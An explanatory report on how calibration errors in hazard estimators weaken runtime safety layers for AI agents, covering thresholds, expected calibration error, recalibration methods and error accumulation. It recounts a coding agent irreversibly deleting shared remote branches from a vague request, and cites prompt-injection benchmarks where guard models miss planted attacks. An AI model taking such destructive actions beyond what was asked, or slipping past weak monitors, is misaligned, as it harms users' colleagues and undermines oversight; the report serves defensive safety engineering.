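# Miscalibrated hazard estimators and the false confidence they give runtime safety layers

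## What a hazard estimator is and how a safety layer uses its score

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or sometimes moving a robot arm. A runtime safety layer checks each proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, usually to a person. A fixed list of forbidden actions is not enough, because the same action can be routine in one context and cause serious damage in another. Many layers therefore rely on a hazard estimator, a model that scores how likely the proposed action is to cause harm or break a rule.

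Such layers are in everyday use. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned one on by default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. Until then, the agent had by default asked its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also warns that the layer relies on classifiers and so does not eliminate risk. The remaining risk depends in large part on the scores, and it can differ greatly from what people think it is.

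### One action, from proposal to decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, stored either locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues often share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local branches.

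When the agent writes the command to delete the branches, the safety layer, which is software surrounding the agent, holds the command back and passes it to the hazard estimator with some context, such as the user's request. The layer then compares the estimator's score with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand. If the score is 0.30, a threshold of 0.20 blocks the command, while a threshold of 0.50 lets it run and delete the branches.

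A block need not end the task. In Claude Code, the refusal goes back to the agent, which can propose a safer action, such as deleting only local branches, and the layer then checks that proposal. Some layers can also hold an action instead of allowing or blocking it. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK, and it holds an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over earlier steps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two thresholds. An estimator that needs little compute decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model that needs more compute decides the rest.

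### The main kinds of estimator

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, labels conversations between people and chatbots. *AgentDoG2* (2026) checks an agent's tool call before it runs and labels it unsafe if, among other things, the call goes beyond what the user authorised. By that standard, the branch deletion would have been safe if the user had named the remote branches, even though the command would have been identical.

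A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that does the same job from written instructions alone. Claude Code's auto mode uses one. *OSGuard* (2026) also uses one to check an agent that operates a computer, and the judge sees the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's candidate action.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors. The model already computes these numbers to produce its next word, so the probe takes very little extra compute to run. The probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has about 350,000 trainable parameters. It gives a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and raises a flag at the first token whose score passes the threshold.

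In robotics and reinforcement learning, the usual estimator is a safety critic, which estimates the chance that a candidate action in the current state will lead to a failure, such as a fall, at any later point. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic in a practice environment where failures did no damage, then used it to reject risky actions in new tasks. Their score adds up the chances of failure at all later steps, but discounts each chance more the further away it is. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a certain failure ten steps away scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So the score isn't quite a probability, and even a perfectly trained critic of this type understates distant hazards.

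Some safety layers compute the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state instead of learning it from examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) does this with model checking, a systematic calculation over a mathematical model of the environment. The results are precise for that model, but they are only as accurate for the real environment as the model is.

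Guard models and prompted judges produce words, so a numerical score takes an extra step. Existing guardrails typically stop at a discrete label, as *ProbGuard* (2026) points out. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, recovered a number by taking the raw values (logits) that the model assigns to its possible label words just before it picks one, and rescaling them to sum to one:

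p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", the score is 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. The calculation doesn't compare this number with how often such actions turn out to be harmful, so it may not be the probability of harm, even though it looks like one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the output scores of neural networks in cars and drones cannot be used as they are to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

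### Misses, false blocks and ranking

A hypothetical estimator has scored 1,000 proposed actions, and someone later determined which were dangerous. The scores fall into three groups.

| Group | Actions | Harm score | Dangerous actions | Observed frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0.01 | 24 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 120 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.30 |
| High | 80 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.75 |

The base rate, the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. (One would hope for far less from a working coding agent, but a high figure keeps the arithmetic visible.)

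At a threshold of 0.50, the layer blocks only the high group. It blocks 60 of the 120 dangerous actions, so its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it allows) is 50%. It also blocks 20 of the 880 harmless actions, a false-block rate of 2.3%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.20, the layer also blocks the middle group, which includes the branch deletion. The miss rate then falls to 20% and the false-block rate rises to 11.8%. Much of the literature calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

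*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describes the same trade-off for the whole system. The safety gain is the part of the unprotected system's hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the part that remains. The availability cost is the useful work that the system no longer does because of the monitor. If every dangerous action in the example did equal harm, the threshold of 0.50 would remove half the hazard.

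Both error rates belong to a particular threshold. To describe the estimator apart from any threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random dangerous action scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

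where S⁺ is the score of a dangerous case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. The invented estimator allows 120 × 880 = 105,600 such pairs. The dangerous action has the higher score in 79,536 of them and ties in 22,848, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5. A figure of 0.86 sounds respectable, yet it is the same whether the operator has chosen the threshold that misses half the dangerous actions or the one that misses a fifth. Gao's complaint is that nobody deploys an AUROC. What operators deploy is a score, a rule for combining scores, and a threshold.

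### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A score is calibrated when, among actions scored p, a fraction p are dangerous. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecast, where it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Only the middle group in the table is calibrated. If the score of 0.01 were calibrated, we would expect 8 of the 800 actions that received it to be dangerous, but 24 are.

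The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues' version uses confidence in the predicted label, which is easy to confuse with the predicted probability of harm. An action with a harm probability of 0.01 is labeled "safe" with confidence 0.99, and an action with a harm probability of 0.95 is labeled "unsafe" with confidence 0.95. When the estimator picks the likelier of two labels, its confidence is always at least 0.5, however small the probability of harm.

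To compute the ECE, sort the N cases into groups B₁, …, B_M of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In the example, the label "safe" is right for 97% of the low group, at a confidence of 0.99. It is right for 70% of the middle group, at a confidence of 0.70. The label "unsafe" is right for 75% of the high group, at a confidence of 0.95. So

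ECE = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 + 0 + 0.016 = 0.032

or 3.2%. Half of that comes from a gap of twenty points in a small group and half from a gap of two points in a large one, and the single number hides the difference. It also drops the sign of each gap.

Applying the same formula to harm scores and observed harm also gives 0.032 here, but the two versions of ECE can differ greatly. An estimator might give 100 actions a harm score of 0.10, when 20 of them are dangerous, and another 100 a score of 0.90, when all of them are dangerous. It understates the hazard by ten percentage points in both groups, so the ECE on harm scores is 0.10. But its confidence in its label is 0.90 for every action, and 180 of the 200 labels are correct, so the ECE on confidence is zero. Someone choosing a safety layer needs to know which version a published figure refers to, because the layer's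 threshold acts on the probability of harm.

### The directions in which scores err

Overconfident scores are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies warrant. They understate the hazard of actions at the low end and overstate it at the high end, as the invented estimator does. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to predictions about surgical patients, gives an extreme example in which a model predicts a risk near 0% when the true figure is 25%, and near 100% when it is 75%. Underconfident scores are too close to the middle, so the safest actions look riskier than they are and the most dangerous ones look less risky. A biased estimator gives scores that are always too low or always too high.

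*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains the two standard numbers medical statisticians use to tell these apart. The calibration slope measures spread. A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. The calibration intercept measures overall bias. An intercept below 0 means the model overestimates risk, and one above 0 means it underestimates risk. Models often have both faults. A model for coronary artery disease, tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04, so its risks were both too extreme and generally too high.

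Some hazard estimators are deliberately miscalibrated. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure, so that a robot errs on the side of caution while it learns. Its designers accept that it will block more safe actions.

The meaning of "overconfident" varies across fields. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on robot safety filters, uses it for a filter that overestimates the chance that an action is safe because its learned simulator predicted a harmless outcome. In this report, that is an understated hazard, which can come from overconfident scores, a downward bias, or, at the high end of the scale, underconfident scores.

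### Why calibration and ranking are different virtues

Suppose an estimator always returns 0.12, the base rate in the example, whatever the action. Exactly 12% of the actions with that score are dangerous, so the estimator is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. It is still useless, because it gives deleting shared branches the same score as listing them. Every threshold blocks either all the actions or none of them, and the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

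Changing the invented estimator's scores from 0.01 to 0.03 and from 0.95 to 0.75 calibrates it, because the scores then match the observed frequencies. Its ECE drops from 0.032 to zero. Its AUROC stays at 0.86 because AUROC depends only on the order of the actions, which has not changed.

One formula holds both virtues. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits the mean squared error of a score into three parts:

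mean squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration

Sharpness is the amount by which the observed frequency of harm varies from one score to another. The variance of the outcome in the example is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its error is the full 0.106. The original, miscalibrated estimator has a sharpness of 0.042 and a lack of calibration of 0.0035, for an error of about 0.067. Its error is lower despite the miscalibration because its scores separate riskier actions from safer ones.

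Calibration matters as well as ranking. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which researchers tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but NICE Framingham would select almost twice as many men because a 20% score from it corresponded to an actual risk below 20%.

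*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) also explains that, because of sampling noise, always predicting the base rate can give a lower ECE than honest, informative predictions. Suppose one action truly has a 30% chance of harm and another has a 70% chance, and each occurs once in the test. Each outcome can only be 0 or 1, so the gap between score and outcome is at least 0.30 for each action, even though both scores are correct. If both actions are instead scored 0.50 and exactly one causes harm, the average outcome matches the score and the gap is zero. A low ECE is therefore not very informative without a measure of discrimination.

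### False confidence

False confidence is trust in a safety layer beyond what its evidence supports. It can be held by anyone who relies on the layer, such as a developer who stops reading commands or a manager who gives an agent the production passwords because a check is in place. It can also be built into software configured to run anything the layer passes. Overconfidence is a property of scores, and either can occur without the other. If an operator has measured that 3% of the actions scored 0.01 are dangerous, and keeps backups for that reason, the scores are overconfident but the operator has no false confidence in them. An operator who checks only that the ECE is zero could end up trusting an estimator that scores every action 0.12, whether or not it is dangerous.

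False confidence is related to an older idea in the study of automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and "overtrust" to mean trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. False confidence is slightly different because it compares trust with the evidence. Relying fully on a safety layer is premature if nobody has tested it on the actions it now faces, even if it works well.

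Statisticians use "false confidence" to mean something else. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) showed that whenever ordinary probabilities represent uncertainty about a fixed but unknown fact, some false propositions have a high chance of receiving a high degree of belief. In their application, poorer tracking data can lower the computed probability that two satellites will collide. The theorem describes a property of the inference method, so it holds whether or not anyone trusts the result.

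Much of the misplaced trust in safety layers may start with what a model is called. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent through hostile instructions planted in its data, it flagged 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%. The model's categories describe harmful content and only partly cover breaches of an agent's rules. An operator who had seen only the curated result would expect 15 in every 100 attacks to get through, but on AgentDojo 46 would.

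## How calibration errors change a single allow-or-block decision

The thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 in the example were arbitrary. Decision theory derives a threshold from two costs: B, the cost of a false block, such as a delayed task, and M, the cost of a missed harm, such as the loss of a colleague's branches. If an action has a probability q of causing harm, blocking it costs (1 − q)B on average, because the block is a mistake only when the action is harmless. Allowing it costs qM on average. Blocking is cheaper when qM > (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

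q > B / (B + M)

By this rule, a threshold of 0.50 treats a missed harm as no worse than a false block, and a threshold of 0.20 treats it as four times as bad. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad (M = 1,000 and B = 1), the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The layer should then block the branch deletion, which scored 0.30, even though the deletion is probably harmless. Elkan (2001) makes the same point about banks in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

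Elkan's general formula also allows for losses from correct decisions. If every block takes the same amount of a reviewer's time, R, even when the action is dangerous, the threshold becomes R/M. With R = 1 that is exactly 0.001, so little changes, but the size of M matters far more. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraud costs the bank the amount of the payment, so each payment has its own threshold. The harm an agent can do also varies from action to action, and using one threshold for all of them amounts to assuming that every harm is equally bad. Deleting a file that has a backup, for example, might be only ten times as bad as a false block, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

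The rule also assumes that the operator knows q. A safety layer has only a score.

### What a wrong score costs

Suppose M = 1,000 and B = 1, and an estimator assigns a score of 0.0005 to a group of actions when the fraction that are dangerous is 0.005. The score is below the threshold, so the layer allows them, with an average loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 per action. Blocking them would have reduced the average loss to 0.995. Understating the hazard therefore adds a loss of about 4 per action, equivalent to four false blocks.

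If we reverse the numbers, so that the score is 0.005 and the true frequency is 0.0005, the layer blocks the action, with an expected loss of 0.9995. Allowing it would have had an expected loss of 0.5, so overstating the hazard adds about 0.5 per action. Both scores are wrong by a factor of ten, but the understatement adds about eight times as much loss.

| Score | True frequency of harm | What the layer does | Cheaper choice | Extra cost per action |
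|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | Allows | Block | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | Blocks | Allow | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Blocks | Block | 0 |

In the last row, the gap between the score and the truth is a hundred times larger than in the other two, and it costs nothing because the layer makes the right choice anyway. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula. If the score and the true frequency c lie on opposite sides of the cost-based threshold t, the extra cost per action is

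(B + M) × |c − t|

and otherwise it is zero. An unnecessary block can never cost more than B, while a missed harm can cost nearly M. Overstated hazard can still be the bigger problem in total, if it affects many more actions. In the example, it would have to affect more than eight times as many.

### Why ECE says little about scores near zero

When hazard scores are near zero, even a serious error adds little to the expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE averages the absolute gap between score and frequency. If an estimator gives 10,000 actions a score of 0.0005 and 50 of them are dangerous, a safety layer that blocks only scores above 0.001 will allow all 50. The ECE is still only 0.0045, or 0.45%. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) typically found an ECE between 4% and 10% in image and text classifiers, so this estimator would appear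 far better calibrated than those classifiers by this measure.

Grouping the scores can hide the error completely. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. With harm scores, the lowest bin would run from 0 to 0.067 and include the threshold of 0.001 and every score near it. Suppose half the actions in that bin have a score of 0.0005 and a true frequency of 0.005, and the other half have a score of 0.01 and a true frequency of 0.0055. The average score and the average frequency are both 0.00525, so the gap is zero. Guo and colleagues suggest using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses, but it would not reveal this error either.

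ECE limits the average loss, but the limit is very high. When a wrong score changes the decision, the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency, so |c − t| is at most the difference between the score and that frequency. If each distinct score has its own group, the average loss is therefore at most (B + M) times the ECE on harm scores. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.013 for the risk score in its safety layer for tool-using agents. With M = 1,000, that ECE allows an average loss of up to 13 false blocks per action, whereas the average loss from blocking every action is at most one.

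Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, asked which threshold to use when all one knows about an estimator is that its ECE is at most α. They looked for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best threshold in hindsight. If the cost-based threshold t lies between α and 1 − α, they show that t is still the right choice. If t is below α, the best threshold is

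1 + α − α/t

or the lowest score on the scale, if the formula gives something lower. With α = 0.013 and t = 0.001, it gives about −12, so the layer should block every action except those with the lowest possible score. To keep the threshold of 0.001, an operator would need to know that the ECE is below 0.001. This is a worst-case answer and it can be too cautious. When Rothblum and Yona tried it on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, assuming a large α threw away much of the benefit of models that had plenty of training data.

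Tests on real classifiers support this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 to represent different severities of error. ECE and three related measures correlated very poorly with how much recalibration improved the decisions. An estimate based on their own loss formula correlated closely with that improvement (r² = 0.88 for one standard recalibration method). Their lowest threshold was still ten times the 0.001 that a layer guarding against rare, severe harms might use, so ECE would probably do no better there.

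Some theorists instead define calibration error by the loss it causes. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu define Calibration Decision Loss as the most anyone could lose by taking the scores at face value in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. As *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains, a low value guarantees a small loss in any such decision. But when the present example is scaled to that range, a missed harm is a loss of 1 and a false block is a loss of 0.001. A seemingly low value of 0.01 would therefore still allow an average loss per action equal to that of ten false blocks.

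A simpler option is to report misses directly. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) added a calibration term to the training of a robot's risk estimator. The added term cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 3.5 without any loss of discrimination, but their main safety statistic is still the miss rate for collisions.

### Distortions that keep the order

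An operator can correct for some miscalibration by moving the threshold. If an estimator always reports a tenth of the true frequency of harm, riskier actions still score higher than safer ones. An operator who knows about the distortion can lower the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0001, and every decision will be the same as with perfect scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that if the true frequency never falls as the score rises, some threshold removes the whole loss from miscalibration. Elkan had already recommended setting the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose ranking tends to be right.

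The experiment needs a lot of good data when harms are rare. If 60 actions have the same score and a true frequency of harm of 0.005, five times the threshold, there is a 74% chance that none of them is harmful. It takes about 3,000 actions without a single harm to rule out a frequency above the threshold of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

Hossain and colleagues chose the thresholds for NEXUS on 63 validation cases. NEXUS applies fixed rules first, and a plan that breaks none of them runs without confirmation if its risk score is below 0.70. If that threshold were set by weighing the harm of each kind of error, 0.70 would mean that an unnecessary confirmation is more than twice as bad as a missed harm, which is probably not what anyone wants. But NEXUS caught the same share of unsafe plans on this benchmark whatever the thresholds, so the data couldn't show whether 0.70 was too high. The pair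 of thresholds that did best in validation was much lower, at 0.30 for blocking and 0.10 for confirmation.

An estimator that ranks actions correctly but misstates their probability of harm leads to wrong decisions when the operator calculates the threshold directly from the losses due to wrongly allowing or blocking an action. If the operator correctly calculates a threshold of 0.001 but the estimator reports a tenth of the true frequency, the effective threshold is 0.01, and the safety layer allows actions with true frequencies between 0.001 and 0.01 that it should block.

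Copying a threshold from another system causes the same kind of trouble. Suppose a team correctly sets its threshold to 0.0001 for the distorted estimator, then switches to a calibrated one without changing the threshold. The layer now blocks actions with a true hazard of 0.0002, at an extra loss of 0.8 each. If the team had instead moved from the calibrated estimator to the distorted one and kept its threshold of 0.001, the layer would have allowed dangerous actions.

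The hardest case is a distortion that differs between contexts. Say that an estimator gives a score of 0.0005 both to edits of local files, where it is correct, and to commands on a production database, where the true frequency is 0.005. If 95% of the actions with this score are file edits, the overall frequency is

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000725

Recalibrating the score to 0.000725 would make it perfectly calibrated on average. The score would still be below the 0.001 threshold, so the layer would allow every database command, with an extra loss of about 4 per command. Lowering the threshold enough to block these commands would also block the file edits, which are 19 times as common.

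Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation among cases with the same score the grouping loss, and measure it by the variance of the true probabilities around their average. It does the most damage when that average is close to the threshold, since some cases are then likely to be on the wrong side. Rothblum and Yona, for example, trained a model to predict death after a brain injury without data on which patients had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model.

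One remedy is to recalibrate separately in each context. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried a version that finds the contexts automatically, and it improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration did. Retraining the model's last layer, or training a second model on top of it, improved decisions even more but required far more computation. More elaborate ways of recalibrating the score alone brought no further gain.

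### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The standard repairs adjust a finished model's scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the new score is

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe / T) / [exp(z_unsafe / T) + exp(z_safe / T)]

The earlier example had logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", which gave a score of 0.27. A temperature of 2 raises the score to 0.38, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.12. Temperatures above 1 correct overconfidence by moving all scores toward 0.5, while temperatures below 1 move them toward 0 or 1.

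Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling after finding that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. In their explanation, the training loss penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Its accuracy on new examples can keep improving while its probabilities become less well calibrated. To correct for this, one chooses the temperature T that gives the highest probability to the true labels in a set of held-out cases. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of their image classifiers from 16.5% to 1.3%.

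Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which label is most likely. With two labels, this means only that no score crosses 0.5. The property is often presented as a safety feature because it keeps the repair from reducing accuracy, but it doesn't stop scores from crossing a safety layer's threshold of 0.001. A temperature of 1.44, for example, raises a score of 0.0005 to 0.005, so the layer blocks an action it would have allowed. That correction is right in this case, but a badly chosen temperature would change decisions just as easily.

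Mattei and Loureiro also show how the method can fail badly. If the model labels every held-out case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 0 or 1. This is a danger when harm is rare. An operator might collect 1,000 ordinary actions, all harmless and all scored below 0.5. Fitting the temperature to them would push every score below 0.5 toward zero, including those of dangerous future actions. As a safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

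Temperature scaling has another limit. It always leaves a score of 0.5 where it is, so it can correct scores that are too extreme or too moderate but not scores that are all too low. Platt scaling can do both. Platt (1999) devised it for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. If z is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", the new score is

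p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

where a stretches or shrinks the scores and b shifts them all in one direction. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. If an estimator understates the odds of harm tenfold across the board, setting a = 1 and b = ln 10, or about 2.3, repairs it. A score of 0.0005 becomes 0.005, and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.91.

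Platt's fitting procedure guards against small samples by setting the target score for each harmless case to 1/(N + 2) instead of zero, where N is the number of harmless cases (Lin, Lin and Weng, *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*). With 30 harmless cases, the target is 1/32, or about 0.03, thirty times the threshold of 0.001. The target drops below 0.001 only with about 1,000 harmless cases. Hossain and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on 60 cases in all, which may be enough for a threshold of 0.70 but provides very little information about scores near 0.001.

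Neither method can repair a bad ranking. Both apply a single curve to every score, and the curve always rises when a is positive, so the order of the actions stays the same. A single curve also gives equal scores the same output, so neither method can separate the database commands from the file edits when both score 0.0005.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves that, with enough data, fitting probabilities and then applying the cost-based threshold gives the best decisions if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the decisions are no longer the best available, and the best fit depends on the cost ratio. Platt scaling has only two adjustable parameters, so its curve could fit well over most of the scale and still be several times too low near 0.001.

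Recalibration also depends on the data used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test cases come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

### Correcting for the base rate

Developers can correct exactly for a change in how common dangerous cases are. They often train and calibrate estimators on sets in which about half the cases are dangerous, because a realistic sample would contain too few dangerous cases to learn from. In use, perhaps one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

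The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Bayes' rule says that the odds for a particular action are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. If only the base rate changes, from b to b′, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

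new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in data where half the actions are dangerous, and 1 to 999 where one action in 1,000 is. Moving from the first setting to the second therefore multiplies the score's odds by 1/999. The new odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.89%, or one dangerous action in every 112 that score 0.9.

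With M = 1,000, the layer should still block such an action, since 0.9% is about nine times the threshold of 0.001. The correction matters more for lower scores. A score of 0.01 on the half-dangerous scale corresponds to a true probability of about 0.00001, so the layer should allow the action. A layer that compared the uncorrected score with 0.001 would block it, along with nearly everything else the agent does. Uncorrected scores need a threshold of about 0.50 instead.

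But that figure depends on the base rate. If the agent starts reading web pages full of planted instructions and one action in 100 becomes dangerous, the right threshold for the same scores falls to about 0.09. An action with a score of 0.40 now has a 0.7% chance of causing harm. A layer still using 0.50 would allow it, and the extra expected loss would equal nearly six false blocks.

Elkan, who proved the correction in a slightly different form, states that it assumes both sets of data contain the same kinds of dangerous actions in the same proportions, and likewise for harmless actions. A test set of crude attacks breaks this assumption if most dangerous actions in deployment are the agent's own mistakes. The likelihood ratios are then wrong as well, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix them.

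When the assumption holds, the correction is a form of Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = ln(1/999), or about −6.9. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this correction because it can't move scores across 0.5. Elkan also warns against choosing the mix of training data to set the costs indirectly, since the mix has little effect on some standard learning methods. He recommends training on the data as given and calculating the threshold separately.

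### The best trade-off the information allows

Recalibrating the scores can improve a safety layer's decisions only up to a limit, however carefully the operator does it. *What Can Be Enforced?* derives this limit from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about choosing between two hypotheses. For any miss rate the operator will tolerate, there is a lowest possible false-block rate, and a layer reaches it by blocking the actions with the highest likelihood ratios first. No other rule, combination of rules or wrapper that uses the same information can do better.

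The invented estimator from earlier puts 1,000 actions into three groups. The high group holds 50% of the dangerous actions and 2.3% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 22. The ratios for the middle and low groups are 3.1 and 0.23. An operator who wants a miss rate of 10% has to block the high and middle groups and half of the low group. The scores don't distinguish between actions within the low group, so the best option is to choose that half at random.

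| Layer blocks | Miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| High group | 50% | 2.3% |
| High group and half the middle group | 35% | 7.0% |
| High and middle groups | 20% | 11.8% |
| High and middle groups and half the low group | 10% | 55.9% |

Halving the miss rate from 20% to 10% means blocking more than half of all harmless actions. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and the base-rate correction can all help the operator choose the right row, but none of them changes the numbers in it. (Strictly, the result covers a single decision. It no longer settles the matter once a block changes what the agent proposes next.)

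Only better information can improve the trade-off, and the estimator has to be able to use it. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The action and the text of the instruction were identical within each pair, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. An estimator that saw only the action could do no better than chance, which is 0.5, at giving the unauthorised call the higher score. When the estimators could also see where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.967, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.561, and a half-billion-parameter model scored 0.500.

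## How errors add up over many actions and several checks

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one episode (a whole task from start to finish), and missing a single danger can be enough to lose a colleague's work. Many operators also run more than one check on each action. In both cases, the overall error rate combines the error rates of single decisions and depends heavily on whether the errors are independent.

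### Missed dangers over an episode

Let q be the base rate, b the miss rate and H the number of actions in the episode. A danger gets through when an action is dangerous and the layer allows it, which has probability qb. The chance that this doesn't happen at a given step is 1 − qb. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that it never happens is (1 − qb) multiplied by itself H times. The chance of at least one missed danger is therefore

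1 − (1 − qb)^H

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the safety layer misses 17% of dangerous actions, a miss rate Anthropic has reported for Claude Code's auto mode. The chance that any given action is a missed danger, qb, is then 0.00017. Over an episode of 500 actions, the layer cuts the chance of at least one danger getting through from 39% to about 8%, which is still about one episode in twelve.

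If the true miss rate is three times as high, at 51%, the risk per episode rises to 22.5%. When the risk is small, it is close to qbH, so a threefold error in q or H changes it about as much as a threefold error in b. An operator who has measured the miss rate carefully but guessed the base rate still doesn't have a reliable estimate of the episode risk. Reducing that risk to 1% in this example would require a miss rate of about 2%.

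*What Can Be Enforced?* derives the same formula and states the assumptions it requires. Each action must have the same chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The layer must apply the same test afresh each time, and its decisions must not affect what the agent proposes next.

### False alarms over an episode

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm per opportunity becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent opportunities, and 64% over twenty. Keeping the chance of any false block to 5% over 500 harmless actions requires a false-block rate of about one in 10,000 per action.

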